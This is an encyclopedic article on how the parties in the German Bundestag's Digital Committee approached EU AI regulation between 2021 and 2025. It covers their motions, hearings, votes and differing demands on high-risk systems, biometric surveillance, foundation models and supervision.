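# Party positions on AI regulation in the Bundestag's Digital Committee, 2021–2025

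## The committee, its powers and the law under debate

The Committee on Digital Affairs (Ausschuss für Digitales) handled digital policy in the 20th German Bundestag, the federal parliament that sat from 2021 to 2025. In those years the European Union negotiated and adopted its law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act (KI-Verordnung), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The committee had no vote on it, because the European Parliament and the Council, in which the national governments sit, decide the wording of EU regulations, which apply directly in every member state. Committee members could only press the German government over how it negotiated and, once the text was final, prepare the national law that appoints supervisors. Their requests during this process are the best evidence of how the six parties in the committee wanted AI regulated.

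### Members and speakers

The committee's seats belonged to the parliamentary groups (Fraktionen), each of which consists of a party's members in the Bundestag and has the right to table motions and to speak. The Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung* (2023), an extract from the minutes of 8 November 2023, lists 34 seats. The SPD, Greens and FDP, which governed together from December 2021 to November 2024, held 19 of them and had a majority over the opposition whenever they voted together.

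| Group | Seats, November 2023 | Rapporteurs on the AI motions |
|---|---|---|
| SPD (Social Democrats, governing) | 10 | Parsa Marvi |
| CDU/CSU (Christian Democrats, opposition) | 9 | Ronja Kemmer |
| Greens (governing) | 5 | Tobias B. Bacherle, Tabea Rößner |
| FDP (liberals, governing) | 4 | Maximilian Funke-Kaiser, Maximilian Mordhorst |
| AfD (far right, opposition) | 4 | Barbara Benkstein |
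| Die Linke (the Left, opposition) | 2 | Petra Sitte |

A rapporteur (Berichterstatter) follows a file for a group and signs the committee's report on it. The names come from two Bundestag reports, both titled *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales* (2023), one on a motion by Die Linke and the other on a motion by the CDU/CSU. Marvi, Kemmer, Rößner, Funke-Kaiser, Benkstein and Sitte also spoke for their groups in the full chamber, according to the Bundestag's *Debatte über die Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023). A group's speaker on AI was not always its digital-policy spokesperson. In the SPD, Marvi took the AI file, while a statement from the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion identifies Jens Zimmermann as the digital-policy spokesperson.

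Rößner chaired the committee and also argued the Greens' case in it. On 8 November 2023 she was ill and joined by video, so her deputy Anna Kassautzki (SPD) presided and Rößner spoke only for her group. Anna Christmann, who answered for the economics ministry that day as its commissioner for the digital economy and start-ups, was also a substitute member of the committee for the Greens.

The Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 17. Sitzung* (2022), the transcript of a September 2022 hearing, lists Joana Cotar as one of the AfD's four full members of the committee. By the following May, she had left the party and Edgar Naujok, previously a substitute, held an AfD seat. Cotar then sat in the committee without a group. The Bundestag's rules of procedure let such members speak in committee but not vote, so she is not counted among the 34.

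The second change in the AfD's list is from Barbara Lenk to Barbara Benkstein. Lenk is listed in September 2022 and in the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 38. Sitzung* (2023), from May 2023, and Benkstein is listed by November. The other three full members and all four substitutes stayed the same between May and November, which suggests that a member changed her surname rather than that a newcomer replaced her. The two are almost certainly the same person, so statements under either name belong to one speaker.

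Die Linke's position in the committee weakened during the term. Its parliamentary group broke up in December 2023, and the remaining members continued as a Gruppe, a smaller unit with fewer rights. By the hearing of 15 May 2024 it had one full seat, held by Anke Domscheit-Berg, with Sitte as her substitute. The Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung* (2024) records that Rößner gave it half the speaking time of the others.

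### What the committee could do about an EU law

The committee routinely questioned the government. Ministries sent officials or junior ministers, and each parliamentary group got a few minutes for both its questions and the answers. On 8 November 2023 Sitte, who was used to the research committee's three-minute statements, spent her whole slot on a speech and a series of questions, leaving no time for a reply. Kassautzki then gave the ministry two minutes at the end to answer. The committee could also demand written information. At the same meeting it asked the economics ministry for a supplementary report by the first full week of December, when Christmann expected the next round of the trilogue, the closed negotiations in which the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission agree on the final text of an EU law.

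The committee invited outside experts to its hearings (Anhörungen). Each expert gave an opening statement of about five minutes, then every parliamentary group had five minutes for questions and answers, starting with the largest group. The groups agreed on a shared list of questions beforehand, and the experts submitted written opinions, which the committee published.

Motions were the third route. After a group tabled a motion, the plenary referred it to a lead committee and usually to other committees in an advisory role. The lead committee then sent back a recommendation (Beschlussempfehlung) to adopt or reject the motion, with a report of each group's view, and the plenary made the final decision. Rößner told the May 2023 hearing that her committee had the lead on the AI Act.

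Die Linke's motion took the form of a statement to the government under Article 23(3) of the Basic Law (Grundgesetz), the German constitution. The article requires the government to let the Bundestag state its position before the government takes part in EU lawmaking, and to take that position into account in the negotiations. The 2013 law on cooperation between government and Bundestag in EU affairs (EUZBBG), which sets out the procedure, is stricter and requires the government to base its negotiations on the statement. If the government cannot get an essential point through, it must enter a parliamentary reservation in the Council and seek agreement with the Bundestag before the final decision there. It may still depart from the statement for important reasons of foreign or integration policy.

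A Bundestag statement therefore does considerably more than an ordinary resolution, though it falls well short of a binding mandate. The duties begin only when the Bundestag adopts the statement, and in this case the committee recommended rejection, with only Die Linke opposed. The Legal Affairs Committee, which also advised, had voted the same way that day. The CDU/CSU framed its own text as an ordinary motion calling on the government to act, so its force would have been political if it had passed.

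### The AI Act in outline

Under the Act's risk-based approach, the legal duties on an AI system depend on the risk of its use and range from none to an outright ban. Most software that uses AI is considered low-risk and faces few or no new duties.

The highest risk category covers banned uses, including social scoring, manipulation that exploits people's weaknesses and, with exceptions, police use of real-time biometric identification (identifying people in public from live camera images). The law is more lenient on retrospective biometric identification, which uses recordings after the event.

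High-risk systems rank below the banned ones and include AI used for purposes that the Act lists as sensitive. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. AI that forms part of an already regulated product, such as a medical device or a machine, can also be high-risk. Providers must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight, and must prove it through a conformity assessment, which either the provider or an outside body carries out. Much of the committee's disagreement was about which uses should count as high-risk and who should check compliance.

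Transparency duties apply across these classes. People should be able to find out that they are dealing with a machine, and providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable form.

Large models trained for many purposes, such as the one behind ChatGPT, fit the scheme badly because nobody knows in advance what customers will use them for. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for them. Committee members mostly called them foundation models, while the final Act uses the term "general-purpose AI models". The Act sets separate duties for their providers, with stricter ones for the most powerful models. National authorities supervise AI systems on their markets, while an AI Office inside the Commission oversees the general-purpose models.

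The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has taken effect in stages since, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. At the May 2024 hearing Rößner set out the original schedule: six months for the bans, one year for general-purpose models, two years for most of the rest and three for high-risk systems in regulated products. The EU changed this schedule in 2026 with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the "AI Omnibus". The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

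| Rules | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses in the 2024 text | 2 February 2025 | No change |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Machine-readable marking of AI output | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before 2 August; no change for newer ones |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
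| High-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| New bans on AI for intimate images without consent and for child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

Under the new application dates, the high-risk duties, which Die Linke wanted to tighten and the CDU/CSU to narrow in 2023, still do not apply in December 2026 (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*). Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) lists the marking deadlines, and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists the added bans.

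### The order of events

- April 2021: The Commission proposes the AI Act. The committee does not yet exist; its predecessor, whose work the Bundestag's *Bilanz der Arbeit des Ausschusses Digitale Agenda* covers, is in its last months.
- 26 September 2022: First hearing, with eight experts, on the proposal and on competitiveness in AI and blockchain. ChatGPT comes out two months later.
- 6 December 2022: The Council settles its negotiating position, a date given in the CDU/CSU-Fraktion's *Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023), the motion that the group tabled the following July.
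- 24 May 2023: Second hearing, on generative AI, with eight experts, the federal data protection commissioner and the vice-president of the federal cybersecurity office. The European Parliament adopts its position three weeks later.
- 6 July 2023: The plenary refers Die Linke's motion to the committee.
- 13 October 2023: The plenary debates the CDU/CSU motion and an AfD motion for nearly 70 minutes and refers both.
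- 8 November 2023: The committee recommends rejecting Die Linke's motion, with only Die Linke in favour.
- 15 November 2023: It recommends rejecting the CDU/CSU motion. The SPD, Greens, FDP and Die Linke vote against the motion, the CDU/CSU for it, and the AfD abstains.
- 13 December 2023: Days after the trilogue ends in a deal, the government reports on the outcome and on a joint AI initiative with France and Italy, two public items in the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung* (2023).
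- 15 May 2024: Third hearing, on how much room the finished Act leaves to Germany, with eight experts and a Commission official.
- November 2024: The governing coalition collapses.
- 29 January 2025: The committee holds its 80th meeting, which the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 80. Sitzung* (2025) documents.
- 23 February 2025: Voters elect a new Bundestag.

The German law to implement the EU AI Act came only under the next Bundestag. A resolution accompanying the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) commits the successor committee, which now also covers state modernisation, to take advice on the matter every six months.

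### How far the records can be trusted

All three hearings have full verbatim transcripts. For ordinary meetings, the Bundestag typically published only an extract covering the public items, but for the three meetings of late 2023 that matter most, it also published the complete record. The *Wortprotokoll der 48. Sitzung* (2023) has 21 pages, compared with 8 in the extract. The *Wortprotokoll der 49. Sitzung* (2023) has 43, compared with 19 in the *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023), and the *Protokoll der 54. Sitzung* (2023) has 29, compared with 21. The committee debated the AI motions in public, so the extracts include those debates, and the extra pages mostly cover other business.

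Committee recommendations need more care because they summarise each group's view in reported speech and can make it sound firmer than what the member said. Where both versions exist, the transcript is the better source. On 8 November, Benkstein warned against prohibitive burdens on small companies and added, a little unclearly, that the demand for a new supervisory authority stood against this. In the published report, the AfD flatly rejects the demand, which may well be what she meant.

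Questions are weaker evidence of a group's position than motions, which commit it to a written demand, or votes, which show which side it took. Kemmer asked the ministry that day whether the body that accredits testers and the authority that polices the market should be separate or merged. Her question showed that the CDU/CSU cared about the structure of supervision, but not which option it preferred. Benkstein's question about how many AI test environments the government was funding reveals even less.

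The votes of November 2023 are only a rough guide to the groups' positions, because governing groups in the Bundestag rarely support opposition motions, whatever they think of the contents. Marvi said several of Die Linke's demands were right but announced a no vote, and the FDP voted against the CDU/CSU motion although it found many of its points important. The reasons members gave are therefore often more informative than the vote counts. The votes are even less informative about the AfD, whose own AI motion was on neither November agenda. The main evidence of what the group wanted is the motion's text and Benkstein's speeches.

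## The SPD, Greens and Die Linke: arguments for stronger safeguards

The SPD, the Greens and Die Linke agreed on much of what the AI Act should contain. Members of all three called for a ban on facial recognition in public places, labels on AI-generated content and a public register of the AI that state bodies use. When Die Linke put these demands into a motion in June 2023, the SPD and Greens voted against it. They did so more because they were in government than because they disagreed with Die Linke about large models.

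### The SPD: trust as a competitive advantage

Parsa Marvi and Armand Zorn, who shared the AI Act file in the SPD group, argued that firm rules would help European companies. In an interview for Meinungsbarometer.info's *Wie gut kann die EU KI regulieren?* on 2 June 2023, Zorn said that rules give people grounds to trust a technology they find abstract. Once people accept it, he argued, more of the economy uses it, which makes European firms more competitive. He added that foreign companies that want to sell in the EU must follow the same rules, so the European standard spreads.

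According to the Bundestag's transcript of the committee's first hearing, on 26 September 2022, Zorn asked Oliver Suchy of the German Trade Union Confederation (DGB) how far the Act would give German and European firms an advantage, adding that the SPD was already convinced it would. Suchy replied that many firms were unsure what an AI system could do and by what criteria it decided, especially in personnel matters. He said large companies with their own data scientists could find out, while the rest depended on the provider's documentation. His answer plausibly explains why documentation duties might help AI spread at home, but it does little to show that they would help firms compete with American or Chinese rivals. Suchy was drawing on experience and on studies mostly by others.

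At the same hearing, Jonas Andrulis, founder of the Heidelberg AI company Aleph Alpha, gave evidence against the SPD's argument. He said the draft tended to weaken his firm because documentation and certification took up its resources and made customers hesitate. Big technology companies could live with regulation, he added, because they could hire whole teams for the paperwork. Zorn said in the June 2023 interview that he mostly heard such fears from established businesses and Big Tech, and that clear rules helped start-ups most because they could not afford large legal departments. Clear rules would reduce legal uncertainty but not the burden Andrulis described, since even a clear documentation duty takes up a larger share of a small firm's staff than of a large one's.

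Zorn also cited a Commission estimate that only 5 to 15 percent of AI applications would count as high-risk, which left about 85 percent with few rules or none. But his group wanted to widen the high-risk category, which would have reduced that 85 percent. Zorn called for this in the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *KI-Verordnung* (2023), a statement of 18 January on the group's twelve points for the negotiations. In the same statement, Marvi called for keeping the broad definition of AI and named three red lines: social scoring, emotion recognition and biometric recognition in public. The twelve points are almost certainly the resolution "from the beginning of January" that Marvi later cited in committee.

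The SPD wanted citizens to have a right to know when a machine was involved and how it had reached its decision. In the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *KI-Regulierung als Chance für Vertrauen und Wettbewerb* (2022), issued on the day of the first hearing, Marvi said people should be told, for example, when they contacted a company's customer service or applied for a job. Where needed, providers would have to explain an algorithm's decision in terms citizens could understand. He also opposed a compromise text from the Czech Council presidency that softened the high-risk classification, calling it a back door for providers of risky systems.

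The SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Leitlinien zur Nutzung von generativer KI in der parlamentarischen Arbeit* (2024), guidelines for the group's own use of AI, said that people with bad intentions would ignore rules on labelling AI-generated content and that users could still remove or manipulate watermarks. The group therefore wanted to teach the public about AI and media as well.

Workers' interests were a recurring concern. Zorn argued in June 2023 that AI used to select applicants or appraise staff should be classed as high-risk. Such systems reproduce the patterns in their training data, and since employers have historically discriminated against women and people of colour, the software could make that discrimination permanent. Suchy had told him at the hearing that companies usually involved employees too late when introducing AI, and that surveys showed staff feared surveillance and a loss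 of freedom in their work. The 2024 guidelines cited *TIME* magazine's report that workers in Kenya had screened violent material for OpenAI for no more than two dollars an hour. They demanded fair pay along the whole supply chain, including a share of the proceeds for authors and artists whose work had been used in training.

### The Greens: legal certainty and hard questions about benefit

Tabea Rößner made the Greens' case on 8 November 2023, in reply to a complaint from Ronja Kemmer (CDU/CSU) that Die Linke's motion was only about bans and regulation. According to the Bundestag's record, Rößner agreed that it was about regulation and said that rules create legal certainty, which companies also want. She cited surveys in which about 15 percent of firms used AI, and she expected the share to rise once the law was clear. The figure does not show why so few firms used AI, and a shortage of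 skills or data could have held them back just as well as unclear law.

Rößner spoke of AI's economic and social potential and did not present it mainly as a danger. She wanted everyone to have access to it, provided they could use it knowingly and on their own terms, so she supported training in companies and media education in schools. She also wanted better labelling, because generative AI makes disinformation campaigns quicker to produce.

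Sabine Grützmacher was more sceptical about the technology's usefulness. At the 2022 hearing, which also covered blockchain, she recalled failed ideas such as a blockchain for school certificates and said the Greens wanted to promote innovation, "not the next buzzword". She asked Jürgen Geuter of the design firm ART+COM how to ensure that anyone using AI had first weighed its costs against its benefits, and which measurable criteria and social effects that assessment should consider.

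Geuter answered that a public body should put a problem out to tender and let bidders propose the technology, instead of asking whether AI or blockchain could solve it. The comparison should include the energy needed to train and retrain a model and the cost of maintaining it, since AI systems perform worse as they age. Grützmacher also asked whether regulators could rate the parts of a modular system separately and derive the rating of the whole from them. Geuter thought they could not, because the risk becomes visible only in the complete application. For example, software that finds faces so that a camera can focus is harmless, but someone can build the same component into a surveillance system.

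Her colleague Tobias Bacherle assumed that nobody can remove every discriminatory factor from an AI system, and asked how the Act could still achieve a high level of protection. Catelijne Muller, president of the Dutch organisation ALLAI, answered that AI turns one person's prejudice into everyone's. She pointed to the Dutch child benefit scandal, in which a system wrongly marked tens of thousands of people as potential fraudsters. In her view, the draft adopted only part of the ethics guidelines she had helped write for the EU.

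The two Greens' questions show their concerns more clearly than the legislation they would have wanted. The group also gave little detail on sustainability in committee, where Rößner endorsed the proposals of the Greens in the European Parliament without discussing them.

### Die Linke's motion, demand by demand

Die Linke's demands are far more specific because the group put them in writing. *Künstliche Intelligenz nachhaltig und sozial gerecht regulieren* ("regulating AI sustainably and in a socially just way"; Sitte, Domscheit-Berg et al., 2023) begins with the people most exposed to discrimination: children, the elderly, people with disabilities, migrants without a permanent right to stay and people on welfare benefits. To protect them, the group called for especially high standards of transparency and explanation for AI systems and a right to have errors corrected. It also argued that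 providers of generative AI were technically best equipped to comply with strict rules.

The motion (20/7419) contains six numbered demands, the first of which has eleven points for the trilogue. Several are terse, and the reasoning behind them is easier to see in the 34 written questions that Sitte, Gohlke and colleagues (2023) sent to the government a month later in *Die Positionen der Bundesregierung in der weiteren Verhandlung zur KI-Verordnung*.

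**High-risk systems.** Die Linke wanted a public authority to check every high-risk system before it reached the market, and it wanted foundation models to count as high-risk. It also wanted no differences in risk assessment within the high-risk category. Its July questions suggest that this demand was aimed at the Council's text, which exempted systems on the high-risk list if they had only an "insignificant influence" on a decision. The group asked how the government defined that term. Marvi had raised a similar concern about a back door in September 2022.

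The group argued that the Act should permanently fix whether the provider or the organisation using a system is responsible for compliance. It feared that duties could shift without anyone noticing, and asked whether a school that used ChatGPT in lessons might become the provider of a high-risk system.

The exemption for research should end once a system is open to the general public or to users outside the research institutions involved. ChatGPT was again the example, since OpenAI had released it to the public labelled as a research prototype. Test environments and trials under real conditions should always have a time limit.

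Die Linke wanted to prohibit, without exception, biometric identification and categorisation in public spaces as well as emotion recognition. It also wanted to ban software that predicts crime, AI that affects how schools judge pupils' behaviour or performance during compulsory schooling, and hidden influence on voters, including political advertising that only selected groups can see. On elections, it went further than the European Parliament, which wanted to treat AI systems that influence voters as high-risk.

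People should be able to have a human review any automated or partly automated decision that has a legal or similarly serious effect on them. They should also be able to get an intelligible explanation, see the personal data behind the decision and learn under what circumstances it would have gone in their favour. With that last piece of information, a rejected applicant would know what to change as well as how the system works.

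The group wants AI-generated content to carry an unmistakable label unless it is purely private. In July it asked about people who might avoid labelling fakes by calling them art or satire.

The group wanted the government to adopt the European Parliament's demands on sustainability. Climate also appears in its demands on training and on the state's own AI, but the group gave no separate argument on climate, even though the title includes the word "sustainable".

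The other five demands concerned Germany itself. The government should review the 2021 copyright rules on text and data mining and find a workable, machine-readable way for creators to refuse the use of their work. It should name at least one supervisory authority and give it enough money to test high-risk systems before they are sold. Civil society and staff in public bodies, schools and universities should receive training on what AI can and cannot do. Scientists, civil society and under-represented groups should have a binding say when standards bodies write technical norms. The fifth demand concerned the government's own use of AI.

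### A public register of state AI

Die Linke had twice asked the government which AI systems it was using. The group concluded from the answers that ministries and their agencies already used AI extensively, without regulation and without following the recommendations of the Bundestag's commission of inquiry on AI. Its motion called for qualified staff to assign every AI system in the federal government to a risk class, for an independent body to review each one every year for necessity, efficiency and sustainability, and for a public register of all the systems.

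At the 2022 hearing, Anke Domscheit-Berg had already asked Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies the social effects of algorithms, whether registers should cover only high-risk systems or everything that public bodies use. Müller said they should cover everything, because nobody can reliably tell in advance how risky a use will be. She said a short entry stating who uses a system and for what purpose would be enough, and that authorities should assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before and during use. She added that the German government had asked for the registration of all uses by public authorities from the start.

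The SPD also wanted a register. In the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *KI-Verordnung* (2022), a statement of 1 April, Marvi and Jens Zimmermann called for one so that people would know where the administration used AI. On 14 June 2023, a week before Die Linke's motion appeared, Zorn listed a national transparency register for public administration among the tasks ahead in the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *KI-Verordnung* (2023). Rößner told the committee that the Greens had long campaigned for one. Die Linke's annual review went further than anything the SPD or the Greens had proposed, but neither party objected to it.

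### The debate of 8 November 2023

Petra Sitte opened the debate by accusing the government of representing the single market very well but fundamental rights, democracy and the environment less well. She based this on the government's reports, its answers to her group's questions and what little had emerged from the trilogue. Her main example was retrospective facial recognition, which she said the government was letting in by the back door despite the coalition agreement.

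Marvi and Rößner then praised a good part of the motion and announced that they would not support it.

| Die Linke's demand | Marvi (SPD) | Rößner (Greens) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on AI content | Supported | Supported |
| Training and education | Supported | Supported |
| Explanation of AI decisions | Supported | Not mentioned |
| A wider say in technical standards | Supported | Not mentioned |
| Register of state AI | Not mentioned | Supported |
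| Ban on public facial recognition and emotion recognition | Not mentioned | Largely agreed |
| Climate rules | Government already acting | Backed the Greens' proposals in the European Parliament |
| Copyright | Did not go far enough | Backed the Greens' proposals in the European Parliament |
| National authority with a budget | Too early | Not mentioned |
| Foundation models as high-risk | Not mentioned | Rejected |

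Every other group joined the SPD and Greens in recommending that the Bundestag reject the motion. The FDP, their coalition partner, called it hostile to technology, the CDU/CSU objected to its focus on bans, and the AfD saw it as over-regulation.

Rößner objected to the substance of the motion. She considered a blanket high-risk label for foundation models too rigid for a technology that was still changing, and wanted a more flexible solution. The SPD shared her view, although Marvi did not raise it that day. A month later, in the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Europäischer Rechtsrahmen für Künstliche Intelligenz verabschiedet* (2023), he and Zorn welcomed the final deal's avoidance of such a label. Both parties would therefore have had good reason to strike this demand from the motion, but a weaker reason to reject the other demands, most of which do not depend on it.

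Marvi's point about copyright was also substantive, but he was arguing for a stronger text. He wanted the Act itself to protect authors and to make developers disclose the protected works they trained on, as the European Parliament had proposed. He also described Die Linke's demand as a change to the EU copyright directive, but the group had asked for a review of the German rules that implement the directive.

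His other two objections have more to do with the SPD being in government. On climate, he said that as far as his group knew, the government was already pressing for more transparency about energy use and emissions, so the Bundestag did not need to correct its position. He was expressing confidence in a government that Sitte had just accused of representing the environment less well than the single market.

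Marvi argued that nobody could properly design or fund the supervisory authority before the Act's final text was known. This is reasonable on its own, but in April 2022, when the text was much less settled, he and Zimmermann had said Germany must set up such an authority early, as some other countries were doing. In June 2023 Zorn had listed the choice of authority among the matters on which Germany had to set its course "now". One can reconcile these statements by separating planning from budgeting, but the SPD was clearly more patient when the opposition made the demand.

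All three parties wanted the register, the government had asked for something similar in Brussels, and neither Marvi nor Rößner objected to it, yet they voted against a text that contained it. Adopting the text as a formal Bundestag statement would have limited what their own ministers could negotiate in the last month of the trilogue, on subjects where the coalition partners disagreed. Neither gave this as a reason, but it explains the vote better than the reasons they gave.

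After the negotiations, the SPD returned to its earlier demands. In the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *„Ja“ zum europäischen AI Act* (2024), issued on 2 February as the member states voted on the Act, Marvi and Zorn called the national supervisory authority one of their most pressing issues. They also wanted Germany to adopt stricter national rules where the Act allows them, to protect people at work and in the welfare system and to limit remote biometric identification.

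## The FDP, CDU/CSU and AfD: arguments for lighter rules

The CDU/CSU, FDP and AfD feared that the AI Act would leave Europe buying AI from American and Chinese companies instead of building its own. All three assumed a European law was coming and wanted it to demand less of companies, especially small ones. They differed more over surveillance, copyright and personal data, which is partly why they never voted as a bloc.

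### The CDU/CSU: Europe's small share of large models

Reinhard Brandl presented his group's motion to the committee on 15 November 2023. According to the Bundestag's record, he said that 73 percent of large models came from the United States and 15 percent from China, with very few from Europe. He thought it more fitting to ask how Europe could produce more models than how best to regulate the few it had. He called this a long-term question of sovereignty.

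The percentages come from a 2023 feasibility study by LEAM, an initiative to build large AI models in Europe, which the motion also asks the government to support. LEAM had an interest in showing a wide gap, though that doesn't make its count wrong. A bigger problem for Brandl's argument is that the gap opened before the AI Act applied to anyone, so the Act cannot have caused it. He needed to show that the new duties would stop Europe from catching up, and the percentages are not evidence of that.

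According to the Bundestag's summary of the plenary debate of 13 October 2023, Ronja Kemmer said that start-ups and mid-sized companies needed rules they could follow in practice, because they lacked the large legal departments of the international tech giants. Armand Zorn of the SPD had used the same fact to argue that small firms needed clear rules most. Kemmer also said that many well-known AI companies had announced they would leave Germany or Europe if the Act went too far. Such announcements are weak evidence, since companies that want lighter rules have an incentive to make them.

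The group had been pressing these points for a year. At the September 2022 hearing, Kemmer asked about the definition of AI and the high-risk class. The next day, the CDU/CSU group tabled its first motion on the Act, calling for room for innovation and competitiveness. Some of its members also wrote twice to Volker Wissing, the FDP minister for digital affairs and transport. They thought the coalition was too divided to negotiate well. The justice and economics ministries shared the lead on the Act, while Wissing's ministry was supposed to conduct the talks in Brussels. In December 2022, Germany accepted the Council's position only with a written statement reserving the right to seek further changes.

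### The CDU/CSU motion, demand by demand

In its second motion (20/7583), of 4 July 2023, the CDU/CSU-Fraktion made six general demands and 17 for the trilogue, many of them tied to particular articles. It liked some parts of the European Parliament's text and disliked others. It supported the move towards rules that vary by sector, which it thought would fit better with American and British regulation. It also liked the shorter route from a test environment to the market.

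The CDU/CSU group wanted a narrower definition of AI, centred on machine learning. The Council's and the Parliament's drafts also covered logic- and knowledge-based methods, in which software applies rules written by people. The group feared that ordinary programs already in use would fall under the Act. This is a fair concern about cost, but a hand-written rule that wrongly screens out job applicants harms them as much as one learned from data. The SPD wanted to keep the broad definition.

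On the high-risk list, the CDU/CSU proposed several cuts:

- The Parliament had added harm to the environment as a ground for classing a system as high-risk. The group wanted to remove it, so that only a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights would count. Otherwise, it argued, almost every application could end up in the category.
- In education, only systems that decide who gets into an institution should count, and not software that supports learning.
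- Software that targets job advertisements at particular people should come off the list. The group wanted room for recruitment based on current skills, which it considered increasingly important for attracting workers from abroad.
- Before the EU listed the recommendation systems of online platforms, it should check whether the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, already covered them.

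The job advertisement demand concerned only who gets to see a vacancy. The motion included no demand to remove systems that sort or assess applicants.

A recurring complaint was that the AI Act overlapped with existing law. The motion names nine laws or areas of law whose relationship to the Act needed clarifying, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Data Act and the rules on medical devices. The CDU/CSU wanted the EU to build on existing rules and technical standards in sectors that already had them.

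The group's demands on data went furthest, and it proposed no new safeguards to accompany them. It wanted a special rule linking the AI Act's article on data to the GDPR's list of lawful grounds for processing, so that developers could use personal data more easily. It also wanted wider exemptions for research, development and testing, and easier use of data in regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out systems under a regulator's supervision.

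It also wanted to delete the Parliament's mandatory assessment of a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights. The group argued that the Act already protected those rights well enough and that the new article was far more detailed than any existing standard in the field. If the assessment stayed, the group wanted the EU at least to drop the public consultation, with its six-week deadline for replies, and align the assessment with the one the GDPR already requires. It also called for slimmer technical documentation, realistic risk management, and logging of energy use limited to what was necessary and feasible.

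The CDU/CSU asked for further documentation relief for start-ups and small and medium-sized companies, and a better chance for them to take part in setting standards. It also wanted a multilingual EU website where a company could complete all the formalities of doing business in another member state. It wanted the Parliament's documentation duties to apply only to very large developers of foundation models, named on a list drawn up by clear criteria. The rest would follow the rules for systems that are not high-risk. The group also wanted to remove copyright duties for foundation models, because it considered the EU copyright directive the right place for them.

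The group opposed large new authorities in Brussels "with sprawling structures" but wanted every member state to interpret and enforce the Act in the same way. It cited data protection, where it believed strict interpretation and fragmented supervision had partly put Germany at a disadvantage.

### The FDP: regulate uses, protect civil rights

The FDP was in government, so the evidence for its position consists of speeches, questions and what Wissing told the committee. Its speakers started with the economic opportunities. On 13 December 2023, according to the Bundestag's record, Maximilian Funke-Kaiser cited an estimate from the economic research institute DIW that the economy would grow by 330 billion euros if half of German companies used AI. Wissing added that companies which failed to use it would fall behind. Both claims concern the value of using AI, and the DIW estimate doesn't measure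 how much of that growth any particular rule would prevent.

Wissing's main principle was that the law should regulate applications of AI and, as far as possible, leave the technology alone. He said nobody could really judge the consequences of regulating the technology itself, because AI was developing so quickly that the rules might soon be outdated, and developers might then move elsewhere. He preferred the G7 code of conduct for developers of the most advanced systems, and said he had personally proposed it. He thought the code would create equal conditions internationally and that countries could only control the security risks of AI together.

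At home, his ministry was setting up Mission KI, a project with planned sites in Berlin and Kaiserslautern. It was meant to connect data from different sectors, support innovation and develop test standards for a voluntary quality label. The label might help an honest small company win customers, but it would not bind companies that chose not to use it.

The FDP showed its concern for small developers at the 2022 hearing, where Funke-Kaiser questioned Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha. Andrulis said the draft tended to weaken his firm. This was the most direct testimony the committee heard for the FDP's case, although Andrulis, as a founder, had a stake in the outcome. In December 2023 Funke-Kaiser asked whether the EU could adapt the Act to new technology without another full trilogue. Franziska Brantner (Greens), state secretary in the economics ministry, said it could, and thought it would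 do so through implementing acts, which the Commission adopts under an existing law. That applied to matters such as the classification of large models, but the EU still needed a new regulation to move the Act's deadlines in 2026.

Maximilian Mordhorst stated the limits of the FDP's liberalism about AI most clearly. On 15 November he told the CDU/CSU that its motion raised many important points and that he shared its worry about being left behind. But he called civil rights the "great dividing line" between the two parties, and said the motion neglected them in the use of AI by both the state and large corporations. He said feeding more personal data into AI could be right in some places, but would get completely out of hand without conditions.

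The text of the motion supports him. It calls for easier use of personal data without naming conditions. It also calls for the removal of the fundamental rights assessment, a demand he did not cite. A month later he asked whether the ban on emotion recognition at work and in education should have covered more areas, and said the FDP was convinced that more had been possible. He also worried that Germans could be subject to surveillance when travelling in member states that cared less about civil rights. On these questions the FDP was closer to the SPD and Greens than to the CDU/CSU.

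### The AfD: against over-regulation and Big Tech

The AfD tabled its motion (20/7578) on the same day as the CDU/CSU, but as a statement under Article 23 of the Basic Law, the form Die Linke had used. In the motion, *Umsetzung deutscher Positionen im Rahmen der Trilog-Verhandlungen zur Verabschiedung eines europäischen Gesetzes*, Lenk, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) warned that German AI producers risked becoming insignificant. The eight largest had earned about 170 million euros in 2021, out of worldwide sales of 383.3 billion. That is about 0.04 percent, but it understates Germany's share because it counts only eight companies.

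Most of the 18 demands concern the cost of regulation and support for innovation. Companies would first have to classify the risk of their own systems. The AfD insisted that this must not become a prohibitive obstacle for start-ups and smaller firms, or something only the global digital corporations could afford, since that would strengthen their near-monopolies. The group wanted simpler and faster conformity assessments for small providers, better access to investors, and pay for the volunteers who represent Europe in international standards bodies. It also wanted publicly funded AI projects to make more use of open standards and open-source software, provided it met security standards.

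The AfD wanted stricter rules in some areas. It called for a general ban on real-time biometric identification for surveillance, an extension of the social scoring ban to private companies, and an international ban on weapons that make life-and-death decisions without a human. But it wanted AI for border protection and for checking travel documents to remain legal. It also wanted to leave member states as little room as possible for stricter national rules, for example to protect workers, while the SPD wanted Germany to use that room.

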